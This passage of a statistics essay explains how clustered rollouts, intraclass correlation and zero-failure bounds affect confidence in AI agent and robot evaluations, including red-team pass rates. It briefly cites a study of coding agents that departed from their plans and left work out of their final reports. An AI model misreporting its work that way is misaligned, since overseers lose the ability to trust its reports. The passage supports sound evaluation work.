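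Milletarì and Kundu simulated a test of the same size, with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, but with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is a beta distribution with $a=b=1$, so $\rho$ is 1/3. The agent succeeded 48% of the time. Pooling all 400 attempts gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while the calculation that kept the tasks separate gave 7.3, which is 2.9 times as large. The design effect for $\rho = 1/3$ predicts a ratio of 2.7. As they increased the number of attempts per task to 100, the pooled standard error kept shrinking, although there were still only 20 tasks.

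### More scenes or more repeats

The following designs all use 400 rollouts and assume the variances estimated above.

| Scenes | Rollouts per scene | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 4.6 | 87 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 10 | 2.7 | 147 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 5 | 1.8 | 227 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.2 | 336 | 0.77 |
| 400 | 1 | 1.0 | 400 | 0.70 |

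Running 87 scenes once each would give the same precision as the original 400 rollouts. Repeating the original 20 scenes, however many times, would never give more precision than 105 independent rollouts. With one rollout per scene, the naive standard error is also correct for the population rate. But an engineer who sees a failure cannot tell whether that scene fails every time or one time in fifty.

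If a new scene takes no more work than a repeat, the best plan is to use as many scenes as possible. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives this advice for language model benchmarks, and recommends repeats only once the benchmark has run out of tasks. But new scenes often take more work, because someone has to rebuild the shelf or write a new software task and its tests.

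Suppose each new scene costs $c_s$ to set up and each rollout costs $c_r$. A budget $C$ then pays for $S = C/(c_s+mc_r)$ scenes, and the variance is

$$\frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)(c_s+mc_r)$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on $m$: $m\,\sigma_b^2c_r$, which rises with it, and $\sigma_w^2c_s/m$, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of rollouts per scene is

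$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_r}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

or one, if the formula gives less than one. The size of the budget doesn't affect $m^*$, so extra money should go on more scenes. With $\rho = 0.19$ and a setup cost equal to ten rollouts, $m^*$ is about 6.5. Twenty rollouts per scene would be the best choice only if setting up a scene cost as much as about 94 rollouts. The tester needs only a rough guess at $\rho$ and the costs, because in the ten-rollout case doubling or halving $m$ raises the variance by only about 12%.

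In a comparison of two agents that run in the same scenes, the differences between scenes cancel if a hard scene is equally hard for both. The cancellation is incomplete if the agents find different scenes hard. Gläßer and colleagues show that only the within-scene noise remains after full cancellation, but they warn that people may tune their robots to a shared list of scenes known in advance. For pairs of language models on the same questions, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that run-to-run noise in the difference was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Repeated runs can therefore be useful in a comparison even when they add little to an estimate for one agent.

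### Correlations measured for language model agents

Mustahsan and colleagues measured the intraclass correlation using 64 attempts per question for most systems. They used GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for reasoning and tools, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents. The correlation ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 across GAIA's three difficulty levels and from 0.496 to 0.735 on FRAMES. At the GAIA values, 64 attempts at one question give as much information as 1.3 to 3.2 independent attempts at different questions.

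Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation as a good sign because it means that the agent behaves consistently on a given question, but it also means that repeats add little to an estimate of the population rate. The two standard errors are easy to confuse, as their paper shows. It recommends the naive formula, which would give GPT-4o's score of 22.7% on the easiest GAIA level a margin of 1.4 points, but the interval in its results table has a margin of 8.7 points, which matches the variation between questions.

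The paper's correlation estimates also fell as the number of attempts per question rose. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the estimate was 0.428 with two attempts and 0.304 with 64. This is partly because the paper uses the variance of the question averages as the between-question variance, without subtracting the chance variation left in those averages. A correlation calculated this way from two or three attempts per question is likely to be too high.

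*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) gives indirect evidence from 15 tasks with five attempts each. Intervals based on whole tasks were typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals that treated attempts as independent. That corresponds to a design effect of about 2.3 and a correlation of about 0.3 between attempts at the same task.

### Run-to-run noise and uncertainty about new tasks

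Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on 500 software issues, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. Depending on the combination, the highest and lowest single-run scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed in a few words. This led to different searches, and only one run fixed the issue.

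Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, reliably detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. These run counts apply only to improvement on these 500 issues and don't account for the chance that the better agent would be worse on another 500.

The reported figures allow a rough estimate of the second uncertainty, which comes from the choice of issues. One agent resolved 34.4% of issues on average, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the issues were a random sample from a larger population, a single run would have a total standard error of 2.1 points. Subtracting the run-to-run variance from the total variance leaves a standard error of about 1.5 points for the choice of issues and gives an intraclass correlation near 0.5. Averaging ten runs would cut the run-to-run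 part to 0.5 points but would not reduce the part from the choice of issues, so the total would be about 1.6 points.

Run-to-run noise can be zero while the uncertainty about new tasks is large. Wang imagines two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and never change their answers. Each score still has a standard deviation of about five correct answers because it depends on which 100 questions are drawn, so a new set could easily reverse their order.

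The opposite problem appears in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, where Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of agent configurations on four scientific tasks, five times each. In 42% of cases, some of the five runs finished and others did not. They conclude that comparing configurations takes about five runs. That is sensible for these tasks, but four tasks are very few for predicting performance on others.

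In robotics, *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports 6,000 episodes over three run seeds on one benchmark. All three runs used the same starting states, and the paper states that its reported deviations describe only replay variation.

### Finding the independent units

To use these formulas, the analyst must know which rollouts share a scene, but file names and seed numbers can be unreliable evidence of this. *Faster and Better?* (2026) found that in RoboTwin, a robot simulator, the same seed could produce different clutter placements depending on how many episodes had already run. Grouping those rollouts by seed would put different scenes into one cluster.

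More often, a test has fewer independent units than it appears to. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) withdrew one of its own claims after finding that 3,200 overlapping trajectories came from only four independent ones. The worst 5% of the trajectories accounted for 92.6% of the total error, and all of that error came from two short stretches of data that were sampled repeatedly. Tasks with different texts can also be related. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) built 201 agent tasks from 47 templates and counted the templates as the independent units. When rollouts share more than one thing, such as a scene and an opponent, a single design effect is not enough, as a later section explains.

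### Why one dataset has several effective sample sizes

The effective sample size depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. Noonan showed this with a name-finding model's scores for 14,041 sentences in 946 documents. Each sample contained about 1,000 sentences, drawn as whole documents, and was used to set a cutoff that a given share of all sentences would fall below. A sample of this size gave as much information as about 217 independent sentences for a cutoff at the median, and about 621 for one at the 95th percentile.

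The relevant correlation measures how strongly two sentences from one document tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff. It was 0.135 with the cutoff at the median and 0.027 with the cutoff at the 95th percentile. The correlation between the scores themselves can be misleading. Noonan constructs pairs of scores that have zero correlation, yet whether one falls below the 90th percentile has a correlation of 0.44 with whether the other does.

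With agents, too, the correlation depends on which outcome is measured. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed coding-agent sessions from 205 software repositories. The correlation within a repository was 0.155 for how far agents departed from their plans and 0.082 for how much of their work they left out of their final reports. Likewise, a driving test needs separate values of $\rho$ for any contact with another car and for contact at high speed, even though both outcomes come from the same rollouts.

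An intraclass correlation $\rho$ measured for ordinary success may be wrong for a rare failure. Suppose a robot arm drops its load in 0.5% of rollouts. If the risk is the same in every scene, $\rho$ is zero. If the arm drops only wet objects, which appear in 1% of scenes, and drops them in half of those rollouts, $\rho$ is about 0.5. Both cases have the same overall failure rate, and we could not tell them apart from the arm's everyday mistakes.

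*Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance*, a study of severe illness in pregnancy, notes that the correlation for a yes-or-no outcome tends to rise with the outcome's prevalence. It cites trials in which the correlation for maternal death was between zero and 0.00051, and a warning that estimates for such rare outcomes are unlikely to be reliable. Even a correlation of 0.00051 matters in large clusters, since 10,000 people per cluster would give a design effect of about 6.

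The tendency is unreliable. In the GAIA results, GPT-4o answered 6.6% of the hardest questions correctly and had the lowest correlation, 0.304. But on a sample of 50 GAIA questions, Qwen3 answered 13% correctly with a correlation of 0.736. The correlation is the same whether we count successes or failures, so an agent that rarely fails could have either a low or a high correlation.

Borrowed values must also be correlations between the outcomes themselves, because the design effect formula used here requires that scale. Some software instead reports a correlation from a logistic model, which describes differences between clusters in log-odds. In *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, a study of diabetes care in Britain, the logistic-model correlation for clinical events was much larger than the correlation between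 outcomes.

The best evidence about $\rho$ for a rare failure comes from observing that failure, but a good agent seldom fails this way. If the test records no failures, the observed failure rate is zero in every scene, so the data cannot show whether the risk is small everywhere or large in scenes that the test happened to miss.

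## What zero failures show

Suppose engineers improve the agent from the 400-episode example and run the new version 20 times in each of 20 newly drawn scenes, and it never fails. If the 400 rollouts were independent, the failure rate could be as high as about 0.75%. But rollouts in the same scene tend to succeed together, so the upper limit could be 2%, 3% or 14%, and we can't tell which is right from the 400 results.

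### The rule of three

An agent with failure rate $p$ gets through $n$ independent rollouts without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05, \qquad p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound for zero failures. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p_U) = -2.996$. For small rates, $\ln(1-p_U)$ is close to $-p_U$, so the bound is roughly $3/n$, which doctors call the rule of three. For 400 rollouts, the exact bound is 0.746%, and the rule of three gives 0.75%.

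James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made the rule well known in medicine in 1983. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, traces it to 1975. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, and stated it for samples larger than 30. In smaller samples the rule overstates the bound. Sorzano, Tabas-Madrid and colleagues (2017), in *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments*, apply it to ten uninfected laboratory animals and get a bound of 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%. For robots, *Physical AI* (2026) gives exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

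Solving for $n$ gives 299 clean rollouts for a bound of 1% and 2,995 for a bound of 0.1%. A lower confidence level requires fewer rollouts. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests learned control policies, needs about 45 clean episodes to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, and would need 59 for 95% confidence. These plans allow no failures. If one of the 299 rollouts fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail at least once in 26% of such tests.

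The bound is the highest rate the test has not ruled out, and the true rate may be far lower. Drug regulators tell companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects first reported after a drug goes on sale. According to the drug safety guide, this can make some side effects look more common than they are. Bayesian limits also depend more on the prior when there are no failures. For 400 clean rollouts, the 95% upper limit is 0.74% under the uniform prior and 0.48% under the Jeffreys prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such differences as a reason to choose a prior that reflects real information.

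### How often an unsafe agent passes

In a red-team test, people or programs try to provoke an AI model into harmful behaviour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often a model with a given rate of harmful responses would pass such a test, meaning it produces none. If prompts are independent, a model that responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 would pass AdvBench, a widely used test with 520 prompts, 59% of the time. The pass rate would be 0.5% for a model that responds harmfully to 1 in 100 prompts and 95% for 1 in 10,000. The largest test in Kaur's review had 2,100 prompts, and the 1-in-1,000 model would still pass it 12% of the time.

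The 59% is the chance that a model with that harm rate passes, which differs from the chance that a model has that harm rate, given that it passed. To work out how much a clean result should change someone's mind, Kaur compares an unacceptable rate $p_1$ with an acceptable rate $p_0$. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean run under the first divided by its probability under the second:

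$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by this ratio. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.77, so someone who started at even odds would still put a 43% chance on the model having the higher rate. Halving the odds would take 1,386 clean prompts, and cutting them tenfold would take 4,602. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, the original 520 prompts would cut the odds about fourteenfold.

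How far the odds need to fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts from even odds and judges releasing an unsafe model to be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs a ratio of 0.01. If the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts for an unacceptable rate of 1% and 9,204 for a rate of 0.1%.

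The two rates describe how often this test produces failures, so they depend on the testers as well as the model. If a skilled team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the team would break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, an unsuccessful campaign is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Either way, the campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts the team tried, because each attempt builds on the last. Testers can measure how often they break unsafe models by using a model they know to be unsafe, but Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports this rate.

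### Why a clean run cannot reveal the correlation

When rollouts share scenes, the chance of seeing no failures depends on the intraclass correlation $\rho$ as well as the failure rate. We estimated $\rho$ in the previous section from how unevenly failures fell across scenes. With no failures, the estimated variances between and within scenes are both zero, so the estimate of $\rho$ is undefined (0/0).

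No estimator can recover the correlation between rollouts in the same scene from a test with zero failures. Suppose one agent fails 0.75% of the time in every scene, and another always fails in 13.9% of scenes and never fails in the rest. The correlation is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. Each has a 5% chance of passing the test of 20 scenes with 20 rollouts each, and when they pass, both produce the same 400 successes.

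The analyst therefore has to assume a correlation or take one from other data. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between attempts at the same task in seven collections of language model agent runs. It was between 0.25 and 0.81 in six collections. It was zero in the seventh, but that collection had only 21 attempts at seven tasks. The agents succeeded on only 16% to 48% of attempts, so these correlations may not apply to rare failures.

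Borrowing a correlation estimate from an earlier version of the same agent is also risky. The estimate of 0.19 in the original 400-episode example came mainly from one scene. If the engineers fixed the problem in that scene, they may have removed most of the correlation too.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider a Bayesian assessor who is unsure whether the outcome of each run depends on the run before, and who gives some probability to successes and failures coming in streaks. The assessor starts out 75% confident that the software's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. As runs without a failure accumulate, the confidence the assessor can justify that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 first rises and then falls.

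Confidence in a system can fall as its clean streak grows very long, because reliability is only one explanation for the streak. The test cases may all have been easy, or the checker may have missed failures. Under the strongest dependence, one success guarantees all the later ones, so a million successes are no more informative than one. A few isolated failures can support more confidence than none, because they are evidence against this kind of dependence.

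Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence compatible with a few stated beliefs, so an assessor with a more definite prior might grow steadily more confident. Confidence also does not fall if the assessor believes the system might be perfect. By their formula, if an assessor is 70% sure the software has no faults and gives a 10% chance that results come in streaks, their confidence would level off at about 87.5%.

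### Zero failures in 20 scenes

A test is clean only if all 20 scenes are clean. If scenes are independent draws, the chance of a clean test is 5% when each scene has an 86.1% chance ($0.05^{1/20}$) of showing no failures. Each scene then has a 13.9% chance of showing at least one failure in its 20 rollouts. Each bound below is the population failure rate that produces this 13.9% under a different assumption about how risk varies between scenes.

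If every scene has the same risk, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.75%. If scene rates instead follow a beta distribution with $\rho = 0.19$ (the beta-binomial model), the bound rises to 1.9%, because failures cluster in the riskier scenes and fewer scenes show any.

The same correlation can arise if most scenes can never fail. Let a share $p/r$ of scenes fail at rate $r$ and the rest at rate zero. The average rate is then $p$, and the correlation is $\rho$ when $r = p+\rho(1-p)$. A scene shows no failures with probability

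$$1-\frac{p}{r}\left[1-(1-r)^{20}\right]$$

Setting this to 86.1% gives $r \approx 21\%$ and a bound of 3.0%. About 14% of scenes are risky, and 20 rollouts in a risky scene almost always produce a failure. In the beta model, some failures come from moderately risky scenes, where 20 rollouts often produce just one. That spreads the same number of failures over more scenes, so a lower overall failure rate is enough to give a scene a 13.9% chance of at least one failure.

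The bound can also be much lower at the same correlation. Suppose 0.17% of scenes always fail and the rest fail 0.74% of the time. The correlation is again 0.19, but the bound is only 0.9%. Nearly all the correlation comes from the few scenes that always fail, and they contribute little to the overall failure rate.

Many analysts would instead use the effective sample size in the exact formula. With 87 independent rollouts rather than 400, the bound is 3.4%. The table repeats these calculations for other correlations, including the lowest and highest of the six positive values from Gan and colleagues.

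| Assumed correlation | Scene rates follow a beta distribution | Most scenes never fail | Effective sample size in the exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75% | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 0.19 | 1.9% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| 0.50 | 4.1% | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| 0.81 | 8.3% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| 1 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The last row gives the bound from counting only scenes, with 0 failures in 20. It holds whatever the correlation is, because the chance of at least one failure in a scene cannot be less than the chance of a failure on a single rollout. It requires only that the scenes are independent draws from the population, but 380 of the 400 rollouts do nothing to tighten it. Gan and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to guarantee the accuracy of automatic judges. Using one attempt per task, they could guarantee nothing in any of their seven collections, although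 one had 382 test tasks.

Running 400 different scenes once each avoids the problem. If none fails, the bound is 0.75% with no assumption about $\rho$. The original test also supports a 0.75% bound if the target is the average failure rate over only those 20 scenes. For a given average, zero failures are most likely when every scene has the same failure rate, so differences between scenes can only make that bound more cautious.

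Clustering also weakens the likelihood ratio. If 400 independent rollouts produced no failures, the odds of a 2% failure rate against a 1% rate would fall 58-fold. In the beta model with $\rho = 0.19$, the same result lowers them only about fivefold.

### Why an effective sample size does not settle the bound

The effective sample size comes from a variance, which depends only on the failure rate and the correlation between pairs of rollouts, but the chance of seeing no failures depends on how all the rollouts in a scene behave together. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves that for any average rate and any positive correlation below 1, two models can have the same rate and correlation but imply different chances of never seeing a failure, however many attempts there are.

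The paper considers repeated attempts at tasks, with an average success rate of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.1 between attempts at the same task. If the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, every task eventually succeeds. If each task has a success rate of either 0 or 0.19, 47% of tasks never succeed. The effective sample size levels off at 10, which would imply that 35% of tasks never succeed, and this matches neither model.

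The same thing happens with the 20 scenes if the testers run each one 1,000 times and still see no failures. With $\rho = 0.19$, the beta model's bound falls from 1.9% to 0.6%, because even a slightly risky scene would probably have failed by then. If most scenes can never fail, the bound stays at 3.0%, because 20 rollouts were already enough to expose nearly every risky scene. The effective sample size gives a bound of 2.8%.

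So the shortcut is too cautious with 20 rollouts per scene and not cautious enough with 1,000. We can check this because the model in which most scenes never fail is the worst case. The quadratic that equals $(1-x)^{20}$ at $x=0$ and is tangent to it at $x=r$ never falls below it between 0 and 1. The average of a quadratic depends only on the mean and variance of the scene rates, so no other distribution with the same mean and variance can make a clean scene more likely. The argument works for any number of rollouts above two. An analyst who assumes a correlation but not a distribution can therefore use this model's bound.

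### 0 of 141 trials in 9 configurations

When an event never occurs in testing, the upper bound on its rate can depend heavily on what counts as one observation. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) reports an event that occurred in none of 141 eligible trials across nine test configurations. The upper end of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval is 2.7% if the trials are independent and 29.9% if each configuration counts as one observation. An earlier draft presented the 2.7% figure as its main gain in precision, but Leong withdrew it because trials within a configuration were too similar to count separately.

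Leong also points out that the correlation cannot be estimated when every configuration has zero events, and uses the effective sample size to calculate the limit for several assumed correlations. The limit is 8.8% for a correlation of 0.1, 16.6% for 0.25, 27.1% for 0.5 and 41.7% for 1. The last figure is higher than the limit from counting configurations because the configurations were very unequal, with 30 trials in each of the three largest and one in each of the two smallest. An average over trials depends mostly on the few large configurations, so it is only as precise as an average over 5.4 equal ones.

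### What to report after a clean run

A report that an agent had no failures in 400 rollouts should also name the unit that the testers counted, such as a rollout, a scene or a red-team campaign, and give the number of clusters and the number of rollouts in each. It should state each correlation it assumes, the source of that value, and the resulting bound on the failure rate. Kaur recommends reporting the exact bound for the actual number of trials alongside one from a model of the clustering, such as the beta-binomial, and advises against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula.

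Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents described how the trials depended on one another.

Even an exact count can leave it unclear whether a failure rate is per prompt or per response. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a harmful response, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. The count supports an interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts that lead to a harmful response. Users care about the share of responses that are harmful, which can't be calculated because the report omits how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

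For the improved agent, a full statement would be: "We ran 20 rollouts in each of 20 randomly drawn scenes and saw no failures. The 95% upper bound on the average failure rate in those scenes is 0.75%. If the correlation is 0.19, as estimated from the previous version, the bound for the population of scenes is 1.9% under a beta-binomial model and 3.0% in the worst case. With no assumption about the correlation, it is 13.9%."

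## Clustered standard errors, and what happens with few clusters

When an agent fails at least a few times, there is some evidence of how its failures cluster. A clustered standard error uses that evidence, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate an intraclass correlation or choose a distribution for the scenes' failure rates. But it needs many clusters, and it can be very inaccurate when most of the failures come from one scene.

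### The clustered variance estimator

Score each rollout $y_i$ as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and subtract the observed rate $\hat p$ to get its residual. Add up the residuals within each of the $G$ clusters, square each total, add the squares and divide by $n^2$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in g}(y_i-\hat p)\Bigr)^2$$

With one rollout per cluster, this is exactly the naive variance. With more rollouts, squaring a cluster's total also multiplies each residual by every other residual in that cluster. Rollouts that fail together add positive products and raise the variance, while the products of unrelated rollouts roughly cancel out. Because the formula includes every pair within a cluster, you don't need to model why two outcomes are alike, whether the cause is a hard layout, a shared seed or damage that one rollout leaves for the next.

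The formula omits pairs from different clusters, so it requires the clusters to be independent. An opponent who appears in several scenes breaks that condition, and the next section covers that case. The formula also requires many clusters, because one squared total is a poor estimate of how much such totals usually vary.

In the 400-episode example, the average scene has 0.4 failures. The residuals therefore add up to 5.6 in the scene with six failures, 0.6 in each scene with one, and −0.4 in each of the other 17. The squares of these 20 scene totals sum to 34.8. Dividing by 400² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.47 percentage points, about twice the naive 0.70.

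### Clustering in language model and agent tests

Miller brought this method from the social sciences to language model evaluation, where many tests include several questions about one passage or one question in several languages. Miller measured both standard errors on results from Anthropic's models.

| Test | Questions in a cluster share | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
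|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | a passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | an original question, translated | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | a passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The ratio of 3.05 on DROP corresponds to a design effect of about nine, so nine questions gave about as much information as one independent question. RACE-H also has several questions per passage but lost little precision, so we can't infer the loss from the presence of clusters alone. To compare two models on the same questions, Miller applies the same formula to the difference between their scores on each question.

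Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *EU-Agent-Bench*, followed Miller's method to test whether agents break European Union law while carrying out ordinary requests. They wrote 60 requests and had a language model produce nine variations of each, changing only names, numbers and minor phrasing. Each agent attempted all 600 versions ten times. Qwen3 8B acted legally 52.7% of the time. Treating the 600 versions as independent gave a 95% interval of 49.5% to 55.9%, and clustering them by original request widened it to 44.5% to 60.8%.

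For six of the seven models, the clustered interval was 2.5 to 3.0 times as wide as the unclustered one (the published table gives the same interval twice for the seventh). With ten equally weighted versions per request, the ratio can be at most about 3.2, and at that value the extra versions would add no information. The 540 variations therefore added little information about how the agents would handle new kinds of request.

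A clustered standard error estimates uncertainty about new clusters, so it doesn't suit the rate on a fixed list of clusters. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) reports confidence intervals for its main score that cover only reruns of the same tasks, but it clusters its error bars for pass rates and costs by task.

### Corrections for few clusters

With few clusters, the formula underestimates the variance on average because it measures residuals from the test's own failure rate, which each scene pulls towards its own result. With clusters of equal size, the estimate averages $(G-1)/G$ of the true variance, so it is 5% too low with 20 clusters, 20% with five and 50% with two. Multiplying the estimate by $G/(G-1)$ removes this bias. In the 400-episode example, this raises the standard error from 1.47 to 1.51 points.

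The corrected variance is right on average but can be off in any one test. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) gives its relative standard error as roughly $\sqrt{2/d}$, where $d$ is the degrees of freedom, usually the number of clusters minus one. The relative standard error is therefore about 32% with 20 scenes and 50% with nine. The US agency has a statistician review any estimate with fewer than eight degrees of freedom.

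Analysts allow for this uncertainty by replacing 1.96 with a quantile of the t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. The multiplier is 2.09 for 20 clusters, 2.78 for five and 12.7 for two. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* has 15 tasks, so it uses a t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom. Every effect that was significant under the normal approximation stayed significant, but the paper still treats its intervals as descriptions of those 15 tasks.

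Clusters of unequal size need a further correction, because a larger cluster pulls the average closer to its own rate, which shrinks its residuals. CR2, which Bell and McCaffrey proposed in 2002, enlarges each cluster's residuals to compensate. For a simple failure rate, if a cluster holds a share $h$ of the rollouts, CR2 divides its residual total by $\sqrt{1-h}$. When all clusters are the same size, this is equivalent to the $G/(G-1)$ factor.

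Analysts usually pair CR2 with degrees of freedom adjusted for the cluster sizes. If one of 20 scenes supplied half the rollouts and the other 19 split the rest equally, the degrees of freedom would fall from 19 to about 3.6, and the multiplier would rise to about 2.9. The test would be nearly as uncertain as one with four or five scenes.

Pedroza and Truong (2017), in *Estimating relative risks in multicenter studies with a small number of centers*, simulated medical trials with 4, 10 or 30 hospitals to compare ways of estimating a treatment's effect. With four hospitals, intervals from uncorrected clustered standard errors covered the true effect only 85–87% of the time, even with t quantiles. A correction closely related to CR2 brought coverage near 95% in most settings. But this was an easier problem than estimating rare failures in a few bad scenes, because the event rate was 15% even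 without treatment and the hospitals differed only moderately.

### Intervals that stay above zero

With a standard error of 1.51 points and a t multiplier of 2.09, the symmetric interval for the 400-episode example runs from −1.2% to 5.2%. The clustered standard error accounts for shared scenes, but the interval can still include impossible negative failure rates, as the Wald interval for independent rollouts can.

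One fix is to calculate the interval on the log-odds, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, which can take any value, and then convert the limits back to probabilities. The standard error of the log-odds is approximately the standard error of $\hat p$ divided by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. Here it is 0.77, which gives an interval of 0.4% to 9.3%.

The other common repair is to convert the clustered variance into an effective sample size and use that in an interval for independent rollouts:

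$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat p)} = \frac{0.0196}{0.000229} \approx 86$$

This is close to the 87 from the intraclass correlation, so the Wilson interval is again 0.5% to 7.6%. The formula works with fractional counts, here 1.7 failures in 86 rollouts.

Survey statisticians have an established version of this method, which Korn and Graubard proposed in 1998 for small proportions. It first reduces the effective sample size to allow for the uncertainty in the variance, using the t quantiles for $n-1$ and $d$ degrees of freedom:

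$$n^* = n_{\text{eff}}\left(\frac{t_{n-1}}{t_d}\right)^2 \approx 86\left(\frac{1.97}{2.09}\right)^2 \approx 76$$

It then puts $n^*$ and $n^*\hat p$ into the Clopper-Pearson formula. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* describes software that can use the same reduced sample size in Wilson and Bayesian intervals.

| Method | 95% interval for the 400-episode example |
|---|---|
| Wald, rollouts treated as independent | 0.6% to 3.4% |
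| Clustered standard error, symmetric | −1.2% to 5.2% |
| Clustered standard error, log-odds scale | 0.4% to 9.3% |
| Wilson, 86 effective rollouts | 0.5% to 7.6% |
| Wilson, 76 effective rollouts | 0.5% to 8.2% |
| Korn-Graubard | 0.15% to 8.2% |

The four repaired intervals disagree most at the lower end, which matters less for safety than the upper end. Their upper limits are all more than twice that of the naive interval. Under the health agency's rules, the 2% estimate would not be published, because the Korn-Graubard interval is about four times as wide as the estimate and the rules allow at most 1.3 times.

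All of these intervals are approximations. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage for independent rollouts, but the guarantee no longer holds when an estimated effective sample size replaces the actual one. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018) simulated 648 combinations of survey design and population, with 10,000 samples for each, in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*. When they estimated the effective sample size from clustered data in the usual way, all the intervals had too little coverage. When they used the true effective sample size, every method they show except the Wald interval did well, so the main problem was the estimate of the design effect.

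Franco and colleagues assumed that every cluster has the same intraclass correlation. They knew this was unrealistic, but it made the estimated effective sample size more stable and, in some settings, cut its typical error by half or more. Coverage was slightly higher than with a close variant of the Korn-Graubard adjustment, but still often too low for the largest clusters with high correlation. They recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior. Their largest clusters had seven members and their lowest average rate was 5%, so a test with 20 rollouts per scene and a 2% failure rate is outside the range they checked.

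When the agent never fails, the clustered variance is zero and the effective sample size is undefined. According to the manual page for `svyciprop`, a widely used R function, none of the function's interval methods works in that case. Parker and colleagues tell analysts to use the actual sample size and have a statistician review the result. For repeated rollouts in a few scenes, using the actual sample size gives the naive bound, which can be far too low.

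### When one scene holds most of the failures

The scene with six failures contributes 90% of the sum of squares (31.4 of 34.8). The standard error of 1.51 points therefore depends almost entirely on whether the testers happened to include that scene.

Suppose the agent fails 30% of the time in 5% of scenes, the bad ones, and 0.5% of the time in the rest. The population failure rate is then just under 2%. A test of 20 scenes has a 36% chance of including no bad scenes. If such a test had two failures, in different scenes, the estimate would be 0.5%, with a clustered standard error of 0.34 points, slightly below the naive 0.35. The Wilson interval would run from 0.1% to 1.8% and exclude the true rate.

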